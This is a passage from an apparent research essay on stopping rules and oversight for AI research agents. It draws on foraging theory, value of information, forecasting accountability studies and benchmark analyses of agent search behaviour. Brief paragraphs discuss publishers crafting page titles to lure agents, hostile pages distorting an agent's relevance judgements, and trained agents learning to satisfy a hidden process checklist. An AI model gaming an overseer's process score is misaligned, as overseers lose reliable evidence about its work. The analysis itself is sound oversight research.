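Some questions also need every piece of evidence. If someone asks whether the drug has ever caused liver failure in a trial, an agent that has read nine of the ten trials and found no case still can't answer no. If it has a 90% chance of finding each trial, independently of the others, it finds all ten only 35% of the time. The search is worth almost nothing until the agent finds the last trial, when its value jumps. A forager that responds only to its current rate of gain would stop searching long before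 then.

Knowing how much evidence remains would help, but that is usually impossible. Huo and colleagues evaluate search methods with a reading budget that depends on the number of relevant documents, and they point out that a real searcher couldn't use it as a stopping rule because that number is unknown. West and Dragut could measure coverage because they chose themes with existing lists to compare against. Even then, their system found 102 entries missing from the list of autism programmes.

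A search that finds nothing can also be informative. Under most of the simple rules for giving up, an empty result is at best neutral and often a reason to leave. But if an agent searches a complete registry for failed trials of the drug and finds none, its answer deserves more confidence. The size of the increase depends on how likely the search was to find a failed trial if one existed. An empty result from a query that misspells the drug's name adds no support, because the query would return nothing even if there were failed trials.

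Scent causes a different problem, because the people who write web pages can fake it. The SNIF-ACT model allows for cues that mislead by accident, but not for writers who mislead on purpose. It gives less weight to each word of a long link, but that doesn't help against a short title that copies the likely question. "Independent trial confirms heart drug cuts hospital stays" has the same scent whether a journal or the drug's manufacturer wrote it. Allowing for a fixed share of false cues wouldn't solve this, since a publisher could try many titles on an agent and keep those that attract it.

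Azzopardi and Roegiest list exposure to hostile sources among the weaknesses of foraging. West and Dragut limit the damage by allowing their system only to search and read, so a malicious page can at worst distort a judgement of relevance. This restriction protects other people's systems from the agent's actions, but it protects the agent's conclusions less, because relevance judgements determine which pages count as gains, and therefore where the agent stays and what it reads.

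Finally, an overseer can't see the gain curve that the theorem depends on. A trajectory records what the agent found before it left a website, but not what it would have found by staying. West and Dragut's system estimates its gains from a language model's relevance labels, and other models agreed with about 87% of those labels. Even perfect relevance labels wouldn't show whether a page's claims were true.

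### What is the next check worth?

Decision theorists have another way to decide when to stop, which starts from the choice that the information will serve. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped to found decision analysis, set out the idea in 1966. The value of a piece of information is the improvement it is expected to make to a decision. If $a$ is a possible decision, $x$ a possible result of looking, and $U$ the benefit that follows, then

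$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a).$$

The first term is the expected benefit of looking before choosing, and the second is the expected benefit of choosing now. Looking is worthwhile when the difference outweighs the resources it uses. By this measure, reading the twentieth copy of a press release has no value if nothing it is likely to contain would change the answer, while a registry search that finds nothing can have a lot of value.

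Abraham Wald had already worked out a stopping rule of this kind for statistics. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, dealt with an investigator who collects observations one at a time to decide between two hypotheses. Let $H_1$ be that an agent's answer is wrong and $H_0$ that it is right. After observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, which are independent once either hypothesis is given, the likelihood ratio is

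$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}.$$

The investigator continues while $\Lambda_n$ lies between two limits, and accepts or rejects the answer when $\Lambda_n$ crosses one. The limits depend on the error rates the investigator will tolerate, and are approximately 1/19 and 19 for 5% errors of each kind. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. An overseer can therefore start with the reliability an answer needs and derive the stopping point from it.

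The same arithmetic shows how much checking one answer deserves. Suppose that an agent's answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and that an undetected error costs 100. A check costs 1. If there is an error, the check exposes it half the time, and the agent then corrects it at no further cost. A check never raises a false alarm, and each one has a fresh chance of catching the error. A clean check is half as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so it halves the odds of an error. After $n$ clean checks, the chance of an error is

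$$p_n = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5^n}{0.2 \times 0.5^n + 0.8} = \frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 2^n}.$$

The next check exposes an error with probability $p_n/2$ and saves 100 when it does, so it is worth $50p_n$.

| Clean checks so far | Chance of error | Value of the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | 11% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.8 |

Another check is worthwhile until the chance of error falls below 2%, so the agent should answer only after four clean checks. If it followed a rule of leaving when no new facts arrive, it would stop after the first, with an 11% chance of error. The average loss, counting both the checks and the expected damage from errors, is 20 if the agent answers at once, 11 with one check, and about 4.8 with a plan of up to four.

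The right number of checks depends on the assumptions. If the penalty for an error is only 10, even the first check only breaks even. If each check catches one error in ten, the agent needs eight checks that find no error before it stops, and it still has a 9.7% chance of being wrong. If every later check relies on the same source as the first and so misses the same errors, the chance of being wrong stays at 11% however many checks the agent makes, so it should stop after one. An overseer who only counts the checks in a trajectory can't distinguish these cases.

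### Which source should come first?

The example treats all checks as alike. Sources that differ can be modelled with a problem solved in Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), in which a searcher faces closed boxes with unknown prizes. Opening box $i$ costs $c_i$ and reveals a prize $x_i$. The searcher may open as many boxes as she likes but, as *The Gittins Index* (2025) emphasises, she pays for each one and keeps a single prize. This is closer to a research agent's position than a forager's running total, because the agent spends effort on everything it reads and delivers one conclusion.

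Leaving aside delays, Weitzman gives each box a reservation price $z_i$, which satisfies

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}[\max(x_i - z_i, 0)].$$

A box's reservation price is the value of the prize already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

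It can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise. After interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the best plan is to try omega first, because a success with omega ends the search. This plan has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for trying alpha first.

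Similarly, an agent may do well to start with a source that will probably be useless but could settle the question. In West and Dragut's law school test, two commercial research agents found over 90% of the schools, more than any of the foraging rules. West and Dragut attribute this to a single accreditation directory that lists almost all of the schools. When their own system reached the directory, it treated the roughly 200 links on the page as more links to rank and follow, and did not identify the page as a nearly complete list.

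Weitzman's model is also an imperfect guide to research. It assumes that the boxes are independent, whereas web pages often copy each other. A searcher who opens a box sees exactly what the prize is worth, while an agent that opens a page may still not know whether the page is right. The searcher also can't take a box without opening it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) removes this last restriction, so the searcher can skip the inspection at the risk of disappointment, much as an agent can answer from memory without checking. The best order for opening boxes and the best rule for stopping may then both change.

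*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies how language models choose between checking and answering. In its simplest task, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each inspection multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Once the model's best guess has a probability above $\gamma$ of being right, it should answer, because even an inspection that removed all doubt would lower its expected reward. Small models could reason about this trade-off in the toy task, but without help, models struggled with similar trade-offs in two more realistic tasks.

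### Can foraging theory absorb the problem?

A defender of foraging theory could reply that all this requires only a better definition of gain. If $r(t)$ is the chance of error that remains after $t$ minutes and $L$ is the cost of an error, let

$$g(t) = L\,[\,r(0) - r(t)\,].$$

An empty registry search now counts as a gain, while the twentieth copy of a press release doesn't. When returns diminish steadily, the marginal value theorem again implies that the agent should leave when $-L\,r'(t)$ falls to the best average rate available elsewhere.

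This version adds to the clean-checks example, which takes the value of the effort a check requires as given, by considering what else the agent could do with that effort. If the agent has a long queue of questions and checks on the others are worth 5 each, it should leave this question after two clean checks, because the third is worth only 2.9. Foraging theory is well suited to dividing limited effort among questions in this way. But the agent would then deliver an answer with a 5.9% chance of error, and an overseer who needs every answer to have a lower chance of error has to impose that limit separately.

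The repair also makes the theory much more complicated. The doctor who collected trials from databases only had to track the time and the number of trials she had found. The repaired version requires the initial chance of error, the harm an error would do, the chance that each check will expose one, and how much the checks tend to miss the same errors. The gains also don't always diminish. When a question needs all ten trials, the tenth is worth far more than the second, so the agent has to value whole plans for continuing, as in McNamara's condition, and can't decide from its current rate of gain alone.

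The new quantities are also hard to measure. West and Dragut's system could apply its rules while it ran because it counted pages labelled relevant, a substitute that a reliable agent can't depend on. Such quantities can be uncertain even in much simpler problems. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies Weitzman's rule to choosing how many answers to sample from one language model. The cost of each sample is known, but the distribution of answer quality must be estimated before the standard calculation can begin.

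Without measurements of how much harm errors do and how often the agent detects them, the repaired theory predicts very little, because almost any stopping point is optimal for some combination of the two. Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting errors in an agent's draft answers and counting how many its checks catch, but the estimate would apply only to errors like those planted.

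## What has been learned from judging human researchers by how they search?

An overseer who can't measure how many errors an agent's checks catch could instead look for habits that tend to go with accurate conclusions. Researchers have studied such habits in people for decades. Some have watched experts judge unfamiliar websites, some have rewarded forecasters for good method instead of accuracy, and others have left out parts of the searches behind medical reviews and rerun them.

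### Leaving the page to check the source

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and looked up social and political questions. The historians and students often fell for features that a website's owner can easily manipulate.

In one task, participants compared the websites of two American doctors' organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, a review of a book by Wineburg, many of the historians judged the sites by their fonts and footnotes, and some decided that the breakaway group was more reputable,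 a mistake the fact-checkers did not make.

The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* reports that students and historians read "vertically", staying on a page to judge it. Fact-checkers skimmed the page and then opened other sites in new tabs for comparison and context, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They were also choosier about which links they opened.

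Lateral reading works because a website's owner controls the logo, footnotes and tone of a page, but has much less control over what other people publish about it. In the marginal value theorem, a forager leaves a patch when its gains have slowed. Lateral reading adds another reason to leave, since a fact-checker leaves a page before collecting anything from it, to find out whether its information is worth having. The second drug agent did something similar when it left the press release for the trial registry.

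Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students also left the page to read laterally but searched poorly, for example by omitting the quotation marks needed to find an exact phrase. An overseer who recorded only whether a searcher left the page would give them the same credit as the fact-checkers.

The historians' habits had worked well for them in scholarly publishing. MiddleWeb recounts that overlapping safeguards there keep citations honest, and that unfamiliar websites lack these safeguards. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew compared the same kinds of people on a contested historical claim and identified successful approaches among both historians and fact-checkers.

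The original comparison had only ten people in each expert group, so it can't show how much of the fact-checkers' accuracy came from lateral reading. The fact-checkers also knew more about how to search and had practised on misleading material for a living. But there is a clear reason why lateral reading should work, which makes it a better candidate for a process signal than the number of pages read, on which a careful vertical reader could easily score higher than a fact-checker.

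### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists have tested what happens when people expect to answer for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability). *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality* (Potter, 1998) describes one of the best-known comparisons, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran in 1996. Participants read background information about a person, only some of it predictive, and estimated the probability that the person held a particular attitude. One group expected an interview about how and why they had used the information. Another expected feedback on accuracy, with a prize for the five best performers. A third group answered anonymously.

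*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements they give a 70% probability turn out to be true. Patil and colleagues cite other experiments in which process accountability led people to search more thoroughly and made them less likely to persist with a failing investment.

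Thoroughness can also make judgments worse. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) found that accountable people made more use of additional informative evidence, but also let uninformative details weaken their predictions. An agent with the same tendency might find that the heart failure trial had missed its main goal, read several pages about the manufacturer's history, and become less sure that the press release was misleading. Accountability has reduced bias in some studies, had no effect in others and made bias worse in others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when each happens.

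One influence is whether people know what the evaluator wants. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) proposed that people who know their audience's views, and haven't already committed themselves, shift towards those views because it is easy. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies didn't tell participants what counted as a good method. The safest response was therefore to consider several sides, which almost anyone would accept. Employees, by contrast, usually know the approved procedure, so they can follow it even where it is defective and then use it to excuse a poor result.

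The kind of task matters too. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three studies in which people judged better under process accountability than under outcome accountability when they could weigh each clue separately and add up the results. Process accountability had no such advantage when they had to read the clues in combination.

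Other experiments found no benefit, or worse results. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 training judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. Their accuracy and strategies were much like everyone else's, but they were less confident when they had to give an explanation. A second experiment, in which people could add up the clues, also showed no benefit. Potter asked people to solve an open-ended problem about parking, and those who had to justify their process chose worse solutions than those who were accountable for the result or not accountable at all. None of her predictions held, so this is only weak evidence against assuming that scrutiny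 of method always helps.

### A ten-month test with forecasters

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes one that ran for ten months, as part of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Its 1,850 volunteers could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All received the same 90-minute training in good practice, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process or on both equally.

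The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years:

- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links they included in each written explanation
- how often they clicked on relevant news stories
- how many comments they submitted as their best analysis

The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful those comments were and how skilfully their writers had applied the training. About eleven people rated each comment. Participants knew roughly how the behavioural half worked, but not which behaviours it counted.

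The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. If $p_k$ is the probability a forecaster gives to outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$B = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2.$$

A perfect forecast scores 0. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and a forecast of 75% for the outcome that occurs scores 0.125. The table gives the average score of each group's pooled forecasts and the share of times that reading a comment led a rater to change a forecast.

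| Judged on | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The gap in forecasting accuracy between people judged on accuracy and people judged on process widened over the season. It was smaller for individual forecasters than for pooled forecasts, and it was not statistically significant on one of the two measures of individual accuracy. People judged on both accuracy and process were individually about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as those of people judged on process alone.

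The process score was well founded, since its four behaviours had predicted good forecasts for three years. But rewarding those behaviours, along with well-rated comments, still produced less accurate forecasters than rewarding accuracy did. This doesn't show that judging process is worse than judging nothing. Forecasters who weren't held accountable for anything scored 0.411, but they are hard to compare with the others because the researchers recruited them separately and gave them no training.

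Box-ticking is one possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. In their *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, Chang and colleagues reasoned that if people were claiming to use the training without really applying it, their claims would no longer correlate with accuracy. Forecasters who reported using more of the training were more accurate, to about the same extent in all three groups. However, the whole statistical model explained only 5% of the variation in accuracy, so other causes could account for much of the rest.

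The ratings are more worrying for anyone who plans to have a person or a model grade an agent's reasoning. Raters found the process group's comments more useful, but that advantage largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the comments' length and the number of training concepts their writers reported using. The process group's comments also changed more minds, but each change improved accuracy no more than the changes prompted by other comments. More accurate forecasters did tend to earn higher ratings, but a group could also raise its ratings by writing more, without becoming more accurate.

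Chang and colleagues had only one chance to design the scheme, and they acknowledge that better guidelines or more tailored feedback might have helped the process group. Its members received process scores once a month, while accuracy scores arrived about three times a month. The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well because it had more than 130 questions with clear answers within months, whereas long-range forecasts offer no such feedback.

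### How much does a wider search change the answer?

Medicine has done more than most fields to open researchers' searches to scrutiny. In a systematic review, researchers try to gather every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. They often combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives larger studies more influence. Reviewers who follow PRISMA-S, a reporting checklist from 2021, list every source they searched, give the dates and publish the exact queries. Under a separate guideline, PRESS, a second search specialist checks the queries for errors such as misspellings and misplaced ANDs and ORs.

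Full reporting lets outsiders rerun a search and find out how much each part contributed. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, did this for 60 reviews by Cochrane, which is known for its exhaustive reviews of medical treatments. They tried every combination of three large databases, with and without checking the reference lists of the studies found, for a total of 14 narrower searches per review. When a narrower search missed studies, they recalculated the results, and Cochrane authors judged whether the conclusion would change. Searching one database alone proved unreliable. Searching two databases, or one plus reference lists, usually led to a conclusion in the same direction, though sometimes with less certainty.

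A follow-up, *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020), measured how much narrower searches changed the effect estimates. It used one meta-analysis from each of 47 of the reviews, with 444 trials and about 360,000 participants in all. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest share among the 14 narrower searches.

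| Effect of the narrower search | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Identical estimate | 34–79% |
| Different estimate, same direction and statistical significance | 13–51% |
| Same direction, but statistical significance gained or lost | 2–6% |
| Opposite direction | 4–9% |
| Too little data for any estimate | 2–4% |

Most of the changes were small. In three-quarters of the meta-analyses, no narrower search changed the estimate by more than about 7%, and none of the estimates that changed direction was statistically significant. One reason is that the trials a search misses are often small. Trials missed by a search of MEDLINE, the best-known of the three databases, had a median of 100 participants, compared with 135 for those it found. Evidence coverage counts trials of 50 and 5,000 patients equally, so it can fall noticeably while the estimate barely changes.

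The exceptions matter more to an overseer. In one meta-analysis of patients who left trials because of side effects, the data for two of the five trials were unpublished and came from the company sponsoring the research. Those two trials carried 82.5% of the weight, and none of the 14 searches could find them. The narrower searches changed the meta-analysis's estimate by a factor of up to 2.39. Adding another large database would not have helped, because the data that mattered most were unpublished.

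These studies also measure agreement with Cochrane's search rather than correctness. Ewald and colleagues note that many trial results are never published and that these tend to be less favourable to the treatment. A narrow search and a broad one can therefore agree because both missed the same unfavourable results. The researchers also expect narrower searches to do worse on less prominent results such as side effects. Two databases would probably be enough for a doctor asking how well the heart failure drug works on average, but not for one asking whether it has ever damaged a patient's liver.

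Finding only one source in an agent's trajectory is therefore a warning sign, but the difference between five similar sources and ten may mean little. It probably matters more whether the agent looked somewhere that could hold contrary evidence, such as a trial registry or a regulator's files.

### Would the same habits mean as much in an AI agent?

Some signals work for people because they require effort. A volunteer who updates a forecast every week for months is probably interested in the question, and that interest may improve accuracy in ways the update count doesn't capture. An agent doesn't get tired or bored, and it can run forty searches just because of a setting in its software, so a high count of searches is much weaker evidence that it took care over the answer.

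Developers can also copy an agent exactly. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among eleven copies is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven human raters, who bring different knowledge to a comment. But copying allows better experiments. Wineburg and McGrew had to compare fact-checkers with people who differed from them in many ways. A developer could give the same agent the same thousand questions with and without an instruction to check each source elsewhere, and attribute any consistent difference in accuracy to the instruction.

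Training is the main reason the human results may not apply to AI agents. Chang and colleagues kept the exact behaviours in their score secret, and forecasters had only about ten monthly reports to guess them from. Reinforcement learning can give a model many thousands of scored attempts, so it can learn to satisfy a hidden checklist. In laboratory studies, the benefits of process accountability appeared mostly among people who didn't know the evaluator's standard, which a trained agent would in effect have learned.

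The training environment also determines which habits are worth learning. Volunteers have already removed much of the deliberate deception from Wikipedia, so an agent trained on a fixed copy of it has little reason to learn to check who is behind a page. It might then approach the open web much as the historians did.

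## Which features of a search predict a correct answer?

Search habits that predict accuracy in people may not predict it in research agents, so it is better to test agents directly. This requires many runs on questions with known answers and a list of the documents each search should have found. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) had both for six agents and 830 questions. Accuracy rose with the share of the evidence an agent retrieved, but not with how much it searched.

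### A collection with labelled evidence

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made sure that nobody else could answer a question within ten minutes and that the AI systems of the time couldn't solve it. One question gives clues that point to Idaho and asks for the state bird.

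Agents normally answer BrowseComp questions on the live web, where search results keep changing and nobody has listed the pages worth finding. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents. They gave a language model each question and its answer, and asked it for web pages that supported each clue. Students then marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the pages. If not, they looked for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours, and 830 questions passed.

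To make the search difficult, the researchers also split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran them through Google and added the results as distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support its clues. Of these, an average of 2.9 are key documents, which contain the answer, sometimes indirectly. For example, if the question asks how many papers someone has published, a key document might be a web page that lists them all.

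Chen and colleagues showed that finding the documents is most of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered 35% of the questions correctly when it had to search with a strong search engine, but 93% when they gave it the labelled documents. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the same benchmark, and on a variant that places the evidence among 553 million documents.

Liu and Zhu ran six agents built on open-weight models. All six used the same software and search engine. Each query returned five results with up to 512 tokens of each document, and a second tool opened a document in full. GPT-4o compared the final answers with the answer key. A program could compute the evidence measures without a model's judgement by matching the retrieved documents against the annotators' labels.

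### Measuring what each search adds

The analysis divides a run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents the agent opens before the next. Let $E$ be the set of evidence documents for a question, and $R_k$ the evidence documents that turn up in episode $k$. After $K$ episodes, the agent's evidence coverage is

$$\text{coverage}_K = \frac{|R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \cdots \cup R_K|}{|E|}.$$

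Suppose a question has six evidence documents. The agent's first search returns two of them, its second returns one of the same two, its third returns none, and its fourth returns a new one. Coverage stays at 2/6 for three episodes and then rises to 3/6. Liu and Zhu call the first and fourth episodes productive, the second redundant and the third unproductive. When an agent finished early, they carried its final coverage forward to compare short runs with long ones.

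### Effort and evidence

The table lists the six agents from least to most accurate. The last two columns give medians per question.

| Agent | Correct answers | Key documents found | Searches | Context used (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86,000 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72,000 |
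| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52,000 |

GLM 5.1 was the most accurate and searched the least, while gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate and searched the most. Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average evidence coverage after 25 episodes, 0.50 with the share of opened documents that were evidence, and 0.16 with the average amount of context used. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

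Liu and Zhu also compared agents on 366 questions for which some agents found a key document and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. These agents could almost never answer from memory. On the Wikipedia questions that Zhao and colleagues used in training, by contrast, an agent often gave the right answer even though the marked evidence was missing. Evidence coverage is probably a weaker predictor on questions that a model can answer without searching.

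Agents found most of their evidence early. About half of the coverage reached by episode 25 came in the first five episodes. The labels show the kind of flattening gain curve that the marginal value theorem assumes, which an overseer normally can't see.

Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, depending on the agent. The extra length added little evidence, since the last new evidence arrived at most about seven episodes later than in correct runs. Agents found about 92% of the key documents in correct runs, compared with 27–45% in wrong runs.

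Between 77.5% and 93.6% of all episodes added no new evidence. A high figure is inevitable because each question has only about six evidence documents. Even if every document is found in a separate episode, a run of 30 searches has only about six productive episodes, and the other 80% add nothing. The labels also cover only documents that support the right answer, so a search that rules out a wrong candidate counts as unproductive, even though a careful researcher might do the same.

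### Evidence never found, and evidence found but misused

An agent can give a wrong answer because it didn't find the evidence or because it didn't use it. Liu and Zhu separate the two by checking whether any key document appeared in the run. They call the error a retrieval gap if none did and a utilization gap if at least one did. The distinction affects what a developer should fix, since more searching won't help an agent that has already found the evidence it needs.

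Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of the errors for five of the six agents and 48% for the other, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's accuracy was almost identical to DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so an overseer who saw only their scores wouldn't know that the two agents tended to fail in different ways. In most retrieval gaps, the agent had found no evidence documents, so it had probably never found the right subject. In the rest, it had found some evidence but not the document with the answer.

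All the agents used the same search engine, so differences in what they found had to come from their queries. The weakest agent found 52% of the key documents and the strongest found 79%.

The line between finding a document and using it is not entirely clear. A document counts as found when it appears in the results, even if the agent never opens it. Most agents opened only one or two documents per question. According to Chen and colleagues, the first 512 tokens of the key documents contain the answer for 86.5% of the questions. For the others, an agent could find a key document without seeing the answer.

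The split also depends on whether runs that ended without an answer count as errors. Tongyi DeepResearch failed to answer 38% of the questions, nearly always because accumulated search results had filled its context window. In many of those runs it had already retrieved a key document. Excluding unanswered questions lowers retrieval gaps from 57% of its errors to 39%.

Some utilization gaps may not be real errors. Liu and Zhu compared each wrong answer with the correct one character by character, and for three agents nearly a fifth of the wrong answers were similar enough to suggest a difference in formatting. They estimate that fixing the formatting would make roughly that share correct. That estimate is probably too high, because the same test would count 1995 as a misformatted 1994.

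GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when given the evidence directly, so even a capable model that had the documents got 12.5% wrong.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) describes 1,243 failed runs for which experts labelled the cause. The two most common causes, mishandled candidates and gaps in search coverage, account for half of the runs, so both problems are common outside this one benchmark.

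### Two ways to look for a state bird

The Idaho question shows how an agent can search actively and still miss the evidence. Its clues include the fifth-tallest capitol building, population growth of 2.1%, the year the governor married, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The correct answer is the mountain bluebird.

GLM 5.1, the strongest agent overall, took the border clue to mean that the answer could lie outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, and then reinterpreted each remaining clue until it seemed to fit. After 38 searches, it answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 tested the clues against possible states and their capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and reached Idaho after 37 searches.

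GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 ran almost the same number of searches, so counting them wouldn't help an overseer tell which model was right. A better warning sign is that GLM 5.1 kept its candidate when the clues didn't fit. Kimi K2.6's method worked, although it spent many searches on states that turned out to be wrong. An overseer who penalised searches that found no evidence would have penalised that method.

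A broad search isn't always better, though. Another question depended on identifying the writer of a 2020 article. GLM 5.1 focused on the person who had interviewed the writer, used that lead to find the writer's name, and answered correctly after 37 searches. Kimi K2.6 kept trying to guess the answer from new angles and failed after 90 searches. GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109 of the 830 questions, and the reverse was true on 68. Liu and Zhu conclude that the better search style depends on the question.

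### How far can the results be trusted?

Six agents are very few for estimating a correlation. When Liu and Zhu repeatedly resampled the 830 questions, the correlation between accuracy and coverage stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. But every resample used the same six agents, so the result can't show whether other agents would follow the pattern. A standard calculation that treats the agents as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 1.00 for coverage, and −0.75 to 0.86 for context use. The correlation with coverage is strong even at the low end of its interval, but the interval for context use is too wide to establish that it is unrelated to accuracy.

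The correlation between context use and accuracy also depends on the choice of average. It is 0.16 using each agent's mean and −0.81 using the medians in the table above. The two differ because a few very long runs raise the means of the three most accurate agents. By either measure, there is no sign that using more context goes with much better answers.

Coverage has a different weakness as a predictor, because its strong correlation with correct answers is partly built into the benchmark. Annotators chose the evidence documents because they support the correct answer. The questions are obscure, so an agent that works its way to that answer will usually have retrieved some of those documents.

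Liu and Zhu fitted a statistical model that compares agents only on the same question, to separate an agent's behaviour from the question's difficulty. The share of key documents found remained by far the strongest predictor of a correct answer. When this share was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a correct answer was 30 percentage points higher. The share also accounted for 56–60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, leaving a substantial part to other abilities.

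When agents disagreed about an answer, the correct ones had made an average of 14 fewer searches. A long search is at least partly a symptom of failure, because an agent that can't find the answer has a reason to keep looking. Stopping an agent sooner therefore wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, however, older models that searched more were generally more accurate. When they raised the reasoning effort of the model gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its average number of searches rose from about 2 to 24 and its accuracy from 13% to 35%. The higher setting also gives the model longer to reason, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gain. The two studies are still compatible, because all of Liu and Zhu's agents typically made at least 14 searches per question. Making only one or two searches is a bad sign on questions this hard, but whether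 an agent makes 15 or 30 does little to predict whether its answer is correct.

**Repeated queries.** Liu and Zhu compared the words in each query with those in the query before it. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of words, the overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

and an overlap of at least 0.85 counts as a repeat. gpt-oss-120b repeated itself on 5.0% of its moves and the other agents on at most 1.5%, after a correction for malformed searches. Across the six agents, ranking by repeat rate was close to the reverse of ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of −0.83. With only six agents, however, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

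Among agents answering the same question, those that repeated queries were slightly less likely to find a key document. But once the statistical model included the share of key documents found, repetition no longer helped predict a correct answer. The effect also lost statistical significance when the model allowed for general differences between agents. A repeated query may be a reason to look more closely at a run, but it isn't good evidence that the answer is wrong.

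The measure also misses most rewording. "Idaho state bird" and "state bird of Idaho" share three of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.75, so the second query doesn't count as a repeat.

Some agents **batch** their queries, sending several at once and then reading all the results together. GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 queries per search turn, while gpt-oss-120b sent one at a time. Batching was the only query habit still associated with higher accuracy after controlling for coverage and for differences between agents. An increase of one standard deviation in batching was associated with a modest rise in accuracy of 2 to 4 percentage points. Kimi K2.6 did well even though it sent almost all its queries one at a time.

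How often an agent switched to a completely new line of enquiry had no clear relationship with accuracy.

### A smaller test on the open web

Liu and Zhu then tested the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions, using a commercial search engine on the live web. Only four of the agents completed the test within the budget. There were no labelled documents, so a language model judged whether each step had uncovered a critical new fact and whether the facts together were enough to answer the question.

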